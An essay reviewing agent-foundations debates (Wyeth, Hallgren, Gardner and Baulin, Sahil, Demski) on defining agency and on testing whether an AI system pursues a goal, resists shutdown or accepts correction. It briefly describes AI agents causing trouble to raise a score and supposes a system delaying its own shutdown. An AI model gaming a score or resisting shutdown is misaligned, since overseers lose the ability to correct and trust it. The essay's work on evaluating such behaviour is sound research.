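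People in agent foundations often say "we are confused about agency" to argue for delaying AI until mathematicians have made more progress. Cole Wyeth, who works in the field, uses the phrase as the title of a post, *We are confused about agency* (2026), but is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists already share powerful concepts for describing agents, such as probability. Agency may just be intricate, as life is. Nearly all organisms evolve, carry DNA and obey the same thermodynamic limits, but they stay alive by many different mechanisms.

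In the discussion below the post, this becomes the view that agents are an empirical cluster. They share properties such as learning and planning towards narrow targets, but no natural sharp boundary separates them from other systems. A doctor can treat influenza without deciding whether viruses are alive. Similarly, testers could leave the word "agent" out of their claim and ask whether the system plans many steps ahead, internally tracks the chance of a shutdown, and accepts correction. Wyeth thinks safety research should concentrate on narrower problems like these, including how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read.

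This is sensible advice for a system that somebody has already decided to examine, but it is less useful when nobody knows which system to examine. Testers who had checked each of OpenAI's agents separately might have missed what the group was doing. A theory that could identify agents without assuming their boundaries in advance would help, and repeated failures of this kind would be a reason to want one.

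Critics of the comparison with life point out that biologists before Darwin could have said much the same about their own field. Wyeth suspects that our understanding of agency is already more formal and complete than biology was in 1800, but admits not knowing the history well enough to be sure.

One reply to the post argues that researchers are confused even though they have a theory, expected utility maximisation, because its anomalies suggest that there is a much better one to find. The reply compares them to physicists before Einstein, who had many accurate equations involving space and time but were still confused.

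Wyeth answers that Einstein started from a specific problem, the fact that light has the same speed for all observers, and that there is no guarantee of an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter thinks elegant theories are common outside physics too, and that a good theory of limited agents should become the theory of unlimited agents as the limits are removed. That requirement is reasonable, but as Wyeth says, it is only a condition an elegant theory would have to meet if one existed.

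The history of astronomy supports both sides. In the nineteenth century, Uranus and Mercury both strayed from the paths astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. Uranus's deviation led to the discovery of Neptune, and the theory survived. Some astronomers expected another undiscovered planet to explain Mercury's deviation too, but general relativity later explained it.

The anomalies of expected utility may also be of different kinds. A dieter who wants the cookie only when it is on the table might just need a more complicated description. The program that takes five dollars instead of ten looks more like the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which required a new theory, because the program does worse when it has more time to think.

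Someone who expects a new theory would treat "this system does not pursue G" as provisional and focus on where the current theory fits badly. For example, Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities predicted most of a model's choices but not how hard it worked. A single idea that explained several of these anomalies and predicted something new about a real AI system would be strong evidence for this position. Wyeth's position would look better if each anomaly needed an unrelated fix.

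### Choosing a model for its predictions

According to *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026), researchers don't have to choose one definition of an agent. Physicists use kinetic theory for some questions about a gas and thermodynamics for others, and researchers in different fields likewise use whichever model of an agent predicts what they care about. A companion post, *A Phylogeny of Agents*, compares the fields to Darwin's finches, whose beaks suited different foods.

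The main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A developmental biologist sees it as pursuing a goal, a computer scientist sees an optimisation procedure without real agency, and a cognitive scientist would probably refuse to call it an agent at all. A control theorist describes it with feedback. If ρᵢ is the density of living material in tube i, and ρᵢ* is a target that depends on the food there, then

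rate of change of ρᵢ = a(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + b × sum over neighbouring tubes j of (ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

Hallgren says this model predicts rapid convergence on the best path. Two connected tubes are enough to check this, one with a target of 1 and the other, which has no food, with a target of 0. If a and b are equal, the densities settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The second tube never empties, but a real slime mould withdraws from routes that fail, so the equation must leave out something important. This is more a problem for the equation than for pluralism, though the value of pluralism depends on how well its models are tested.

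Pluralism would replace one vague test of the claim about G with several definite ones. A control theorist would disturb a shutdown procedure and see whether the system resists. An economist would see whether the system sacrifices another goal to keep running. An evolutionary biologist would ask whether developers tend to keep the versions that are harder to switch off, which could produce a resistant system even if no version planned to resist. If all three found nothing, the claim would be much better supported than by any one test alone.

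A developer could pick whichever model makes the claim true. To prevent this, the developer would have to name the model and its predictions before running the tests. If one model kept predicting better than the rest in every field, there would be little reason to keep the others. Hallgren's survey offers a slight hint of a common core, since it lists goals and limited computing power as necessary in all six fields it covers.

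### Doing without agents

Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, want AI research to move away from the concept of an agent. They argue that words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of how a language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and may even mislead researchers into trying to engineer vague mental states. They think current AI systems only give an impression of agency, and that organisms are arguably the only fully autonomous systems so far. They would rather study world-models, the dynamics of whole systems and how physical materials compute.

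Those who would drop the concept of agency would presumably want to replace "this system does not pursue G" with a claim about dynamics, such as "from these starting conditions, its outputs stay within this range". That would avoid arguments about boundaries and goals. But a system could delay its own shutdown by sending any of a thousand different emails, and we couldn't tell what they had in common from a list of the numbers behind each one. Dennett's stockbroker example has the same problem. A description can greatly improve our predictions even if it adds nothing to our knowledge of the mechanism. The case for dropping the concept would be much stronger if somebody could predict this sort of behaviour from the dynamics alone, with similar effort.

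Another option is to keep the concept of an agent but avoid building agents. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Eric Drexler's proposal that superintelligence might take the form of many narrow services instead of one general agent. Developers could then examine each service separately. They would still need to know whether the services, once connected, had begun to pursue a goal together, so this plan also needs a test for agents.

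### When acting becomes cheap

All of these positions assume that the conditions in which people use the agent model will stay roughly as they are. The researcher Sahil, formerly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts this. Sahil's *High Actuation Spaces*, a project proposal for AI Safety Camp 2024, is about situations in which making things happen takes extremely little effort and time, though always some. Imagination is the standard example. If someone asks you to picture a laptop painted like a zebra, your brain rearranges itself almost at once. Sahil expects technology to make more and more of the ordinary world behave like this.

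Sahil thinks theorists are wrong to treat an advanced agent as if thinking or changing its mind used no resources. The mistake is similar to expecting money to lose its physical basis entirely. Money has become physically thinner as people moved from cows to coins to cards to cryptocurrency, and on a graph its thickness seems about to reach zero. If we plot one divided by thickness instead, the curve rises forever, because the thickness keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

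This can matter when a program can be copied. Suppose someone has $1,000 to spend on running copies of a program. At a dollar each they can run 1,000 copies, and at a cent each 100,000. If we round the price down to zero, we can't calculate the number of copies. That number grows without bound as the price approaches zero, unlike the temperature of a gas, which approaches a definite value in its limit.

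If acting takes little effort, this could also make the agent model less accurate directly. An agent model works only if the goal lasts longer than the actions that serve it, just as the summary equation for a gas works only if the discarded details fade quickly. If a system takes ten hours to finish a task, but people and other programs rewrite its instructions every hour, predictions based on the original goal will soon fail. The system's boundary may be equally short-lived if it can copy itself or hand over its work.

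One response is to track purposes instead of mechanisms. *Collaborating with Sahil K to develop a DAG formalism to express instrumentality*, a funding application, proposes diagrams in which an arrow from x to y means that x is useful for y, not that x causes y. If you are buying milk to make tea and the shop is shut, you will go somewhere else for the same purpose, even though the causes have changed. Testers with such a diagram could look for a part of the system in which everything served G and nothing served the purposes of the rest of the system. The applicants didn't yet know whether the mathematics would work.

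Demski (2025), in *What, if not agency?*, explains another part of Sahil's programme, which is to aim for "co-agency". An agent thrives almost anywhere, whereas a co-agent helps almost anyone inside it to thrive. Demski compares the first to a robot superhero and the second to a powered suit that makes its wearer the hero. Safety then depends on a relationship between people and AI that somebody has to maintain, as doctors, relatives and the immune system all help to keep a person well. On this view, testers could never permanently establish that a system "does not pursue G", and would have to check again whenever the system or its surroundings changed.

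The plan assumes that AI systems won't turn against people in the meantime. Sahil expects them to be slow to develop effective self-preservation, because they don't care about their hardware the way animals care about their bodies. Demski doubts this and suspects that a little work would be enough to make an AI system care about the right hardware. The events of July 2026 suggest another difficulty. OpenAI's agents caused trouble in pursuit of a score, which an agent can do without caring about its own survival.

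The prediction about goals is easier to test than most in this debate. Researchers could track, over long deployments, how often AI systems' apparent goals change and how long predictions based on last week's goal stay accurate. If the goals prove stable even when they are easy to change, the ordinary agent model will still work under the conditions Sahil describes.
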